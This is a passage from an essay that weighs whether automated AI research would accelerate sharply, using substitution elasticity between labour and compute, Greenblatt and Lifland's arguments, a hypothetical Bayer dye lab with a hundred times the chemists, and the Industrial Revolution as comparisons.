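|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 47 |

The steps match only when the elasticity is about 1. Below that, SlowCorp achieves very little and AutomatedCorp gains little, because each company is short of one input that the other can't replace. So a strong feeling that SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing is poor evidence for a large speed-up, since it could equally mean that labour and computing power are bad substitutes.

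Greenblatt and Lifland discuss a version of this objection using the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but grow hardly any more with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If computing power and research labor had to stay in a narrow balance, that growth should have made it obvious. But if useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's versions, the number of experiments researchers could run changed much less than computing power did.

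Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly than we do. Moving to our speed would look to them much as moving to AutomatedCorp looks to us. They argue that we should expect similar gains unless we have evidence that returns fall off just above human speed. This is a reasonable starting point without other evidence, but most of the researchers in Forethought's interviews said that experiments would be the main obstacle if labour became abundant.

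### Bayer with a hundred times the chemists

In 1896 Bayer tested about 2,400 colours and put 37 on the market. Suppose its figures were the same in 1900, except that it had a hundred times as many chemists working with the same dye-house. The chemists would make about 240,000 colours a year, but if the dye-house was already at capacity, it could still test only about 2,400.

The chemists would probably send the colours that looked promising at the bench. If quality follows a bell curve, the dye-house never makes mistakes, and the chemists' judgement has a correlation of 0.3 with the final result, sending the best-looking 1% would produce about 190 saleable dyes. That is roughly 5 times the 37 that Bayer would get if the chemists sent colours at random. A correlation of 0.5 would produce about 420, or roughly 11 times the random figure, although customers would probably not have wanted so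 many new colours in a year.

With a hundredth of its chemists, Bayer would have made 24 colours a year and found a saleable one every two or three years, while the dye-house stood almost idle. This hundredfold loss is far larger than the gain from adding chemists, because the dye-house's capacity is fixed. Sceptics expect the same asymmetry when AI researchers multiply faster than chips.

A real firm would have tried to get around the shortage. With thousands of spare chemists, Bayer could have put some to work on a faster test for fading, and others on drugs, which didn't need the dye-house. BASF's small catalyst reactors were a shortcut of this kind. Greenblatt and Lifland's optimism makes most sense if AI researchers would find many such workarounds.

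An AI developer can also ease the shortage in a way Bayer could not, because a more efficient training method lets the same chips test more ideas. A new dye did not increase the capacity of Bayer's dye-house. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if experiments must keep pace with the largest training runs, because the same method also makes those runs more powerful. In that case, chips limit the developer's research much as the dye-house would have limited Bayer's.

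### Whether the Industrial Revolution is a better comparison

The old labs gave inventors better tools and colleagues, but people still did all the inventing. In the Industrial Revolution, machines took over work that people had done by hand, and factories could build more of those machines. In this respect, automated AI research is more like the Industrial Revolution than like the old labs.

The Industrial Revolution also had strong feedback loops. In the 1770s the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore cylinders accurately enough for James Watt's steam engine. Wilkinson then used one of Watt's first engines to blow air into an iron furnace. Growth in British living standards eventually rose from very little to a lasting 1% a year or more. Anyone who relies only on the history of industrial labs may therefore underestimate how much a new kind of machine can change.

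But the change was slow. By most modern estimates, British output per person was still growing by well under 1% a year around 1800. Shortages moved from one task to the next, as they did in the labs. Spinning machines made so much yarn that demand for weavers rose. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but the number of handloom weavers kept growing into the 1820s.

Machines did not take over inventing in either the Industrial Revolution or the old labs, and this is the difference that matters most for self-sustaining acceleration. Machines spun yarn and pumped water out of mines, but people still designed every better spinning machine and engine. The Industrial Revolution is therefore a better guide to the effects of machines doing people's work across an economy, while the old labs are a better guide to the effects of growing research effort.
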